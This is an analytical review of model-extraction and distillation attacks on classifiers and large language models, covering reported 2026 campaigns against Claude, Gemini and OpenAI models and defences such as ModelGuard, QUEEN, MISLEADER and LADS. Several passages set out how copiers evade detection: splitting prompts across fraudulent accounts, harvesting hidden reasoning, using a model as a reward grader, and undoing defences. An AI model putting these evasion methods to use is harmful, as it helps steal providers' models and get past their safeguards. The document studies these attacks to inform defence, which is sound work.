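In other recent theoretical work, Khouna and colleagues proved bounds on the number of queries for extracting decision trees, but did not address whether an owner could recognise those queries. Wang and colleagues look for the best defence when the owner can alter the answers, which Karchmer's definition does not allow. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already warned that altering answers offers "no free lunch", because the owner may have to give up some accuracy to prevent extraction.

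## How does the tension change with large language models?

Someone who copies a large language model usually wants a particular skill from it, such as programming. The copier collects the model's text answers to many written prompts and trains another model on them. Researchers call this distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the new one as the student. AI companies call it a distillation attack or adversarial distillation when the copier has no permission.

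A request to fix a bug makes a good training example, and customers routinely send such requests. This removes most of the conflict between useful and ordinary queries for single prompts. The conflict returns when the owner looks at thousands of prompts together, or when the copier asks for something the owner hides, such as the model's reasoning.

### Random words and natural text

Early work on copying language models still used strange queries. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019) copied models built on BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text and that developers adapt to tasks such as answering questions. They used no real data for the task. Instead, they queried each victim model with random sequences of words, combined with simple rules suited to the task, and made a copy only slightly worse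 than the victim for a few hundred dollars.

Nonsense queries worked because the attacker also started from a pretrained model. That model already knew English, so it only had to learn the task from the victim's answers. The road-sign attack by Atli and colleagues also used pretrained networks, which gave it a similar advantage.

More natural text produced better copies of the model than random words did. Switching to it made an attacker's queries both more informative and less odd. Krishna and colleagues also tried a defence that screens for nonsensical inputs, but it stopped only naive attackers.

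Attackers who target today's language models have little reason to send nonsense, because realistic prompts are easy to find. Public collections such as WildChat contain real conversations, and a language model can write more prompts on any subject. Realistic queries are much harder to get for an attacker who needs hospital scans.

### How much an answer teaches

A road-sign classifier's answer picks one of 43 classes, so it carries at most 5.4 bits of information. Suppose a language model writes a 300-word answer, and the student's perplexity on it is 4 per word, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words each time. The answer then carries 2 bits per word, or 600 bits in total. Many of those bits concern only phrasing, but the answer also contains the steps of a solution, which a label would leave out.

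The copier doesn't need to trace a decision boundary when answers are this rich. It usually has the thief's goal of training a student model that does the task well, so the student's agreement with the original model matters little. Agreement is also hard to define because two good answers may share few words, so researchers tend to test students on benchmarks instead.

Short answers can be valuable too. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Anthropic's model Claude grade work against a rubric, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Typically, the student writes attempts and the reward model scores them. A grade carries only a few bits of information, but it applies to whatever the student is currently getting wrong. Older attacks do something similar when they use a half-trained surrogate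 to guide the next queries. Grading requests also look ordinary, because many developers use language models to mark text.

The most sought-after output is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which customers normally see only in summary, if at all. OpenAI explains in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) that this hidden reasoning can contain information the final answer omits.

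OpenAI tested how much the reasoning adds by training two versions of one student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what a customer sees, including summaries. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the first version usually did better after an initial round of training. After a further round, the second version did better except when both could use the largest amount of computing tested, where the first was still ahead. Customers' ordinary view of the model was therefore already a strong source of training data.

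The conflict between authenticity and informativeness returns when an attacker tries to extract a model's hidden reasoning. Few customers need that reasoning for their work, so even a single prompt that tries to obtain it stands out, as an image blurred between a 5 and a 7 does.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, three American companies complained that others were copying their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini model. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested answers from OpenAI's models.

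Anthropic gave the most detailed account, accusing three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says the campaigns focused on programming, using software tools, and agentic reasoning, which means planning and carrying out multi-step tasks.

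In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models, starting in late 2024 at the latest.

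On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to the fullest press account, The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a telltale pattern from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and it had shut the campaign down by 28 July.

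Such campaigns appear to be frequent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, according to OpenAI's November post, the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer.

These totals are very large, but the average account sent far less than they suggest. The table includes two more accusations by Anthropic. One concerns Alibaba and uses figures that CyberScoop reported in July. The other concerns Moonshot and comes from a September report that Tom's Hardware describes in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

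| Alleged campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, against Claude | Not stated | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, against Claude | Six weeks | 28.8 million | 25,000 | About 1,150, or 27 a day |
| Moonshot, against Claude | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56, or 6 a day |
| Several operators, against OpenAI's models | Two days | 16,000 with the pattern | Over 4,000 | At most 4, or 2 a day |

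A programmer using an AI assistant could easily send 27 requests in a day. A few accounts may have sent thousands, which an average would not show. Still, a per-account request limit low enough to stop the typical account in this table would also stop many customers.

The 300,000 requests in the third row were customers' requests that Moonshot passed on to Claude, so real people had apparently written them for their own purposes. They were perfectly authentic by any measure that looks at prompts one at a time.

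### Ordinary prompts, unusual traffic

Anthropic gives an approximate example of a prompt from the campaigns. It tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. An ordinary user might write the same prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

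Accounts whose prompts look ordinary individually can still be suspicious as a group. Suppose an operator divides a list of 10,000 programming tasks among 200 accounts, so that each account sends 50. Each account looks like an ordinary customer, but no two ask the same question, and together they cover the whole list. If 200 unrelated customers had each picked 50 tasks at random from that list, they would have covered only about 63% of it and often repeated one another.

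The only clue in this example is how the accounts relate to each other, as in the theoretical attack that sends random inputs from one account and altered copies from another. But a real owner doesn't have the operator's list and has to work out which accounts belong together. A firm that divided its own work among 200 employees would show the same lack of repetition.

Repetitive wording can also have an innocent explanation. A company that sells a reporting tool may send the model the same instructions with every client's spreadsheet, which could mean tens of thousands of near-identical prompts a week. Such a company would normally use one account in its own name, so repetition across hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts is better evidence of extraction than repetition alone.

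The subject matter of the prompts is harder to interpret, because providers have treated both narrow and broad coverage as evidence of copying. Anthropic lists a massive volume of requests in a few areas as a hallmark of distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning from the breadth of the questions, which covered a wide variety of tasks in languages other than English.

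Both inferences may be right. An individual customer usually asks about more than one topic but far from all of them, so an account or group of accounts can be unusual for covering too little or too much. But some honest customers also fall at each extreme. The reporting company sends one kind of request, and a researcher comparing models in twenty languages sends nearly every kind.

Programming questions are also a poor way to recognise a copier. According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted the abilities that most set Claude apart from other models. Customers would choose Claude for the same abilities, so a copier and a typical customer may ask about much the same subjects.

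OpenAI's July case was easier in this respect because the requests had an unusual aim. Investigators could start from a pattern in the prompts and use it to find more users, but two people who send similar prompts may not know each other. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers were testing a related weakness in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. Some people who try to extract hidden reasoning are therefore studying security, and OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators it saw were a single actor.

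### Accounts, payments and networks

Stream detectors for classifiers compare an account's queries with each other or with a reference set. A large provider can also see who pays, where requests come from and when they arrive, and much of the published evidence does not depend on what the prompts contained.

| Report | Signals in the prompts | Signals in accounts and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
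| Anthropic, February | Repetitive structure; heavy concentration on skills that are valuable for training | Shared payment methods; coordinated timing; linked internet addresses; details attached to requests |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Over 100,000 prompts; wide range of tasks; attempts to obtain reasoning | None described |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Anomalous or malicious prompts | Usage out of proportion to the subscription; new accounts that use their maximum at once; traffic on the scale of a large business |
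| OpenAI, September | A shared pattern in attempts to obtain hidden reasoning | Fraudulent accounts and related networks |

Account signals are useful where prompt signals fail. Natural prompts won't hide the connection between accounts that share a payment card and send synchronized requests. Karchmer's theorem is about queries, so it doesn't apply to this evidence.

These signals also produce false alarms. Employees of one company may share a payment card, and every student at a university may appear to connect from the same IP address. A start-up could use its maximum allowance on the day it launches a popular product. Even a correctly identified account may carry innocent traffic. Anthropic found distillation requests mixed with those of unrelated customers, who would lose access if Anthropic closed the account.

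Account and network evidence also helps establish who was responsible for extraction, which is a separate problem from detecting it. A prompt about data analysis reveals almost nothing about who sent it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts pointed to deliberate extraction, while Anthropic named the companies on the basis of internet addresses, request details, infrastructure and reports from industry partners. Anthropic also says that some request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's published product plans.

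No provider sees all of a campaign that uses several companies' models, which is one reason the agencies want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their evidence. OpenAI passed its July findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Sharing could expose connections that one company would miss, but it could also spread one company's mistake, so that a wrongly accused customer loses several services at once.

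### How far to trust the accusations

These accounts all come from the US government or from companies that say others copied their models, and neither source is neutral. Anthropic used the same post to argue for export restrictions on advanced chips. *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero.

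The accusations could still be true. The companies hold the traffic records, and outsiders have confirmed at least one part of the story. The researchers testing hidden reasoning told OpenAI that it could be extracted, and OpenAI investigated and agreed. This is good evidence that such attacks could work, but not of who carried them out.

Anthropic and Google publish neither a false positive rate for their detectors nor an estimate of how much distillation they missed. In their executive summary, the agencies recommend signs to monitor but do not indicate how often honest customers show the same signs. Google says it recognised the attack on Gemini in real time, but not how many of the 100,000 prompts it had answered by then.

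Counts of closed accounts can't fill this gap. If a service has a million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand each week, it would act against 1,000 innocent accounts a week even if nobody were copying the model. We can't tell from OpenAI's weekly totals, which range from thousands to tens of thousands, whether almost all of those accounts were real offenders or a good number were mistakes.

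OpenAI published one measured improvement in November. In an internal test, automated attackers that adapted to the defences recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts under GPT-6 Astra's first safeguards, but in only 0.2% under GPT-6.2 Astra's. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These results are impressive for the combined safeguards against the attacks OpenAI tried, but they measure how well the company protects hidden reasoning, not whether it can recognise a copier who only wants ordinary answers.

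The public evidence about who was responsible is even thinner. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. OpenAI also did not disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the attempts succeeded.

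The timeline in the agencies' advisory can't be right as written. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1's release to early 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

Even where the copying is well established, its effect on the student model is uncertain. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and Anthropic attributes those companies' rapid progress in significant part to American models. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the disputed answers, a comparison like the one OpenAI ran on its own student models. Only the accused companies could run it on their models.

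### Theft or ordinary practice?

All sides agree that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Google Cloud sells distillation as a service, and the US agencies call it legitimate and useful. The companies object to distillation without permission, which their terms of service forbid.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry argued that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. That description of distillation is true but doesn't answer the complaint about permission. Whether the allegations lack grounds is harder to judge while so much of the evidence remains private.

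Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In their advisory two months later, the agencies said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The two claims may be compatible, because a company could train a model partly on Claude's answers and still deny that distillation created it. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment in July. Public replies from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI are hard to find.

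Some journalists doubt that "theft" is the right word. Fortune (2026) presents the dispute as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and Ars Technica calls Google's use of "intellectual property theft" a "somewhat loaded position". The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* is openly ironic about the complaints, presumably because these companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

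That objection concerns fairness, not whether the campaigns took place, but it does point to a difficulty for detection. A customer who trains a model on an answer can send exactly the same prompt as one who only reads it, and the owner can't see what either does with the answer afterwards on their own computers. Google's list of those it caught includes researchers as well as private companies, and some of them may have regarded their work as ordinary science.

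Fraudulent accounts are easier to deal with because a company can close an account for a false identity or a forbidden location without deciding what its prompts were for. Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, includes breaches of its location rules in its accusation. Closing accounts on these grounds is a practical way to act against the campaigns, but it wouldn't help against a copier who signs up under a real name in a permitted country and sends ordinary programming questions.

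## What protects a model when an attacker's queries look ordinary?

Karchmer's theorem covers defences that monitor queries and can respond only by refusing service. A model's owner can also change its answers. Early defences that do this still depend on recognising strange queries, while newer ones are meant to make every answer less useful for training a copy.

### Wrong answers for strange queries

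Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi proposed Adaptive Misinformation in 2020. It works as follows:

1. The owner trains the victim on its usual data plus some unrelated pictures, so that it learns to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs.
2. An OOD detector scores each query.
3. If the query looks ordinary, the API returns the victim's true answer.
4. If the query looks strange, the API returns a wrong answer from a separate misinformation function.

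In 2021, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi proposed the Ensemble of Diverse Models. As Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain in *QUEEN* (2024), the owner trains several models together to detect out-of-distribution queries and alters the answers to them. An ensemble can help with detection because models that agree on road signs may still disagree about a photograph of a dog. The attacker gets an answer to every query and can't easily tell which answers to discard.

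Both defences become less effective as the attacker's queries become more ordinary. Suppose a detector flags 95% of strange queries and 5% of ordinary ones, and every flagged query gets a wrong answer. An attacker who sends only strange queries gets 95% wrong answers. That share falls to 50% if half of the queries are ordinary, to 14% if 90% are, and to 5% if all of them are, which is the same share that customers get.

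If the best possible classifier can tell single attack queries from ordinary ones with 60% accuracy, the share of wrong answers a defense gives attackers can differ from the share it gives customers by at most 20 percentage points. At 50% accuracy, the two shares must be equal. A better detector can't remove this limit, because the calculation already assumes the best possible one.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence of this effect in *ModelGuard*. They sent the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs to two victim models protected by Adaptive Misinformation. One classified 200 bird species, and most ImageNet photographs don't show birds. The other classified 256 everyday categories, many of which ImageNet also contains. For copies trained only on labels, the defence cut accuracy from 49% to 27% on birds, but only from 72% to 67% on everyday objects. The victims differed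 in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how ordinary the queries were. The defence also lowered the accuracy of the study's victims on their own test pictures by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

### The "no free lunch" argument

Chandrasekaran and colleagues came to doubt defences more generally after trying to protect linear classifiers. Their first defence changed each answer with a small, constant probability. This raised the price of extraction from about nine cents to $3.65, which would hardly deter an attacker. A second defence, from earlier work by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, changed answers in a way that depended on the query. It held up better against attackers who synthesised informative queries, but failed against passive learning, in which the learner trains on random labelled examples.

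These results led to their "no free lunch" warning about lost accuracy. They offered it as a suggestion for further research, not a theorem, but the standard definition of passive learning makes the reasoning more exact. Suppose a defence changes the labels of a share η of ordinary inputs. The original model then disagrees with the defended service on that share. With enough examples, a passive learner can get within ε of the best rule available to it, so its copy disagrees with the service on at most η + ε of ordinary inputs, and with the original on at most 2η + ε. If the defence changes 2% of the labels and ε is 3%, the copy disagrees with the original on at most 7% of ordinary inputs.

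A defence can still slow extraction if it forces the attacker to learn passively. For a linear classifier with 100 features and an error of 1%, ignoring constants, passive learning takes about 10,000 examples, while well-chosen queries take about 460, roughly 20 times fewer. But at a hundredth of a cent per answer, 10,000 answers cost only $1.

The argument depends on conditions that leave the owner some room to defend the model. The attacker needs enough ordinary inputs and enough honest answers, the examples must be independent, and the attacker's training method must be able to learn the model. The argument also covers only labels, so an owner may be able to withhold the probabilities without making any label less accurate.

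### Hiding how sure the model is

ModelGuard alters the probabilities that the victim model returns. The owner looks for probabilities that would leave a copy's answers as far as possible from the victim's true answers, while keeping the most likely class the same. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1, and the total change across all classes, which can be at most 2, must stay within a set limit.

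One version, ModelGuard-W, assumes that the attacker will train directly on the altered answers. An attacker who knows the method can try to undo it by applying the same alteration to many possible true answers, keeping those that produce the answer they received, and averaging them. Copies of the bird classifier reached 32% accuracy without this step and 68% with it, close to the 71% they reached when the classifier was undefended.

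The stronger version, ModelGuard-S, returns the same altered answer in place of many different true ones. For each class, it keeps a list of answers it has already given. When the victim produces a new answer, ModelGuard-S returns the first answer on the list that is within the limit. If none is, it returns the new answer unchanged and adds it to the list.

For example, suppose the limit is 1 and the list for stop signs begins with (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The victim outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the next photograph. The total difference is 0.6, so the API returns (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) again, and the attacker can't tell that the victim's confidence was lower. Sending the photograph again doesn't help, because the first match is always the same.

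Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how well any attacker can recover the true probabilities. For *N* queries and *C* classes, the expected squared error, added up over all the answers, is at least

( *NC* / 2π*e* ) × exp( 2*h* / *NC* )

where *h* measures how uncertain the true answers remain after the attacker has seen the altered ones. Grouping more answers together increases *h*. But this is a limit on recovering probabilities, and a copy may classify pictures well without them.

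The table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any tested attack produced. Under the "labels only" defence, the model returns the predicted class but no probabilities.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Labels only | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 everyday categories | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 200 bird species | 82.2% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
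| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

Adaptive Misinformation looks almost useless here, but partly because the strongest attack used information a real attacker wouldn't have. To save computing time, Tang and colleagues searched for possible true answers only near the actual true answer.

ModelGuard-S protects the model about as well as returning only labels, but it leaves honest users some information about confidence. They can, for instance, use the returned probabilities to spot unfamiliar pictures. With a limit of 0.75 or less, the probabilities did this with an AUROC of at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for labels alone.

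None of the attackers in these tests had pictures from the victim's own distribution. ModelGuard-S doesn't need to recognise strange queries, so it would also alter the answers given to an attacker who had such pictures. But altering the probabilities would probably achieve little, since Shafran and colleagues found that they hardly improved a copy's accuracy once the attacker had more than a little real data. ModelGuard-S keeps every label correct, so the "no free lunch" argument still applies to it.

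### Answers that undo training

QUEEN, short for "query unlearning", limits how many true answers a client receives about typical inputs. For each class, the owner maps the training pictures onto a plane and draws a circle around their centre, whose radius is their average distance from it. Chen and colleagues found that pictures near the centre of a class train a better classifier than those at the edge, so they treat the inside of this circle as sensitive. Each new query that lands there covers a small part of the circle, and once a client's queries have covered more than a set share, QUEEN starts to return false answers.

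The false answers are meant to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. The owner trains several small models as stand-ins for the attacker's copy and averages their predictions. The answer is then

2 × (the stand-ins' prediction) − (the victim's true answer)

If the stand-ins predict (0.6, 0.4) and the true answer is (0.8, 0.2), QUEEN returns (0.4, 0.6). If a copy also predicted 0.6 for the first class, this answer pushes its prediction down by 0.2 instead of up by 0.2. When the formula gives impossible probabilities, QUEEN uses valid ones that push the copy in nearly the same direction. For queries outside the circle, it changes the probabilities as much as it can without changing the label.

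In tests with ImageNet and similar pictures, this worked extremely well against attackers who trained on the answers as given. It worked much less well against attackers who kept only the labels:

| Victim | Copy, answers as given: no defence → QUEEN | Copy, labels only: no defence → QUEEN | Best copy against QUEEN | Victim's own accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4% → 10.0% | 83.8% → 81.2% | 84.2% | 92.7% → 90.0% |
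| CIFAR-100 | 66.7% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 53.5% | 58.4% | 76.1% → 74.2% |
| 200 bird species | 80.8% → 0.5% | 73.1% → 69.9% | 70.2% | 82.4% → 80.7% |
| 256 everyday categories | 83.6% → 0.4% | 73.0% → 69.4% | 72.4% | 86.8% → 83.2% |

An attacker who ignored the probabilities lost 1.0 to 3.6 points, while honest users lost 1.7 to 3.7. This roughly fits the "no free lunch" argument, because QUEEN can't spoil labels for the attacker without risking spoiling them for honest users too.

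QUEEN's best response to the argument is to ration honest answers. Chen and colleagues try to calculate a safe ration from Hoeffding's inequality, which shows how many examples are enough to estimate a copy's error reliably, but not that a copy trained on fewer must be bad. Rationing also affects honest customers, because someone who sends many clear, varied photographs of stop signs will cover the circle just as an attacker would. An attacker with several accounts could get a new ration for each one, a problem Chen and colleagues leave to other defences that examine internet addresses. They didn't test an attacker who had the same kind of data as the victim.

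### Replacing the model with one that is harder to copy

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, explicitly drop the assumption that attack queries are OOD. They argue that large models learn from broad public data, so attackers may well have similar data. Their defence replaces the victim *V* with a new model *D*, trained against a simulated copy *S*:

min over *D*, max over *S*, of [ average over ordinary *x* of *L*( *V*(*x*), *D*(*x*) ) − λ × average over altered *x* of *L*( *S*(*x*), *D*(*x*) ) ]

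The first loss keeps the new model close to the original on ordinary inputs. The second rewards it for giving answers that the simulated copy can't match, and λ sets the weight of this second loss. The owner simulates the attacker's queries by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring the training pictures. Training alternates between improving the copy and changing the new model to make copying harder. The owner does this for three different network designs and returns the average of their predictions.

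The objective still relies on a difference between the attacker's queries and ordinary inputs. If the altered pictures were ordinary ones, *D* would have to stay close to *V* on them, so the simulated copy could do well by becoming a copy of *V*. The defence would then work only if the attacker's network or training method couldn't produce such a copy.

The paper's theory doesn't remove this difficulty. Cheng and colleagues bound the difference between a copy's loss on an attacker's generated queries and its loss on ordinary inputs. The bound grows with the distance between the two distributions and is zero when they match. Because it is an upper bound, a large distance doesn't guarantee that the copy will do badly.

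The defence worked better than this reasoning might suggest. Against Truong and colleagues' data-free attack on CIFAR-10, it reduced the copy's accuracy from 87% to 41%. Against another data-free attack that used only labels, accuracy fell from 85% to 71%. The Knockoff Nets copy fell from 85% to 55%, while a rival defence that the paper calls EDM, presumably the Ensemble of Diverse Models, left it at 69%. Honest users lost no accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.5%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gain to the ensemble, which requires the owner to run three networks for every query.

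The Knockoff Nets result is the closest to a test with ordinary queries. Cheng and colleagues describe those queries as similar to the victim's training data, but don't name the dataset. The copy's 55% accuracy would be surprising if the pictures matched the training data, because the defended model labels 95% of such pictures correctly. Shafran and colleagues' attacker reached 79% with only 5,000 of the victim's training pictures. The attack may have used less similar pictures, or the altered probabilities may have harmed the copy's training. A test in which the attacker used real CIFAR-10 pictures and saw only labels, not probabilities, would help to settle this. Cheng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

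### Sharing randomness between accounts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (LADS), use this randomness to protect the model without making any individual answer worse:

1. The provider sorts each prompt into a group of prompts with similar meanings.
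2. It counts how many prompts from that group the account has already sent.
3. A secret function turns the group and the count into a seed, which determines the random numbers for the answer.

If two accounts each send the same prompt as their first in a group, they get the same answer. Each answer still follows the model's usual probabilities, and the answers to any one account remain independent of each other, so a customer with a single account notices no difference. But someone who collects answers through many accounts gets less variety than they would from the same number of independent answers.

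In a simplified version of LADS without prompts, all accounts get the same first answer, the same second answer, and so on. If a copier collects 50 answers from each of 200 accounts, only 50 of the 10,000 answers are independent. The standard bound on the gap between a student's training error and its error on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so the bound is about 14 times larger than if all 10,000 answers were independent. With prompts, the effect depends on how many groups the copier's prompts fall into, and LADS works best when there are far fewer groups than accounts.

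Diao and colleagues tested this with a large Qwen model as the teacher. They rewrote each maths or programming problem in nine ways and collected answers to all ten versions. Under LADS, prompts in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in sorting.

| Test | Student | Before training | Usual sampling | LADS | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
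| GSM8K (maths) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

Copying became less effective, but every student still improved considerably. This test used queries that an ordinary customer might well send, unlike the tests of the image defences.

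LADS gets around the "no free lunch" argument by removing the independence between examples, so it doesn't have to make answers less accurate. But this works only when answers are random, so it couldn't protect a road-sign classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture. It also doesn't stop a copier with one account, though that copier would have to collect answers slowly or risk attracting attention. Honest organisations that use many accounts would get less varied answers too, and Diao and colleagues suggest giving some of them, such as academic evaluators, separate access.

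The test also favoured LADS because the copier asked for ten answers to essentially the same problem, and the results weren't compared with those of a student trained on one answer per problem. A copier who divides 10,000 different tasks among 200 accounts would be much harder to stop. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that shared randomness may have little effect when the prompts differ substantially, and that their guarantee doesn't cover a copier who works out how the provider groups prompts.
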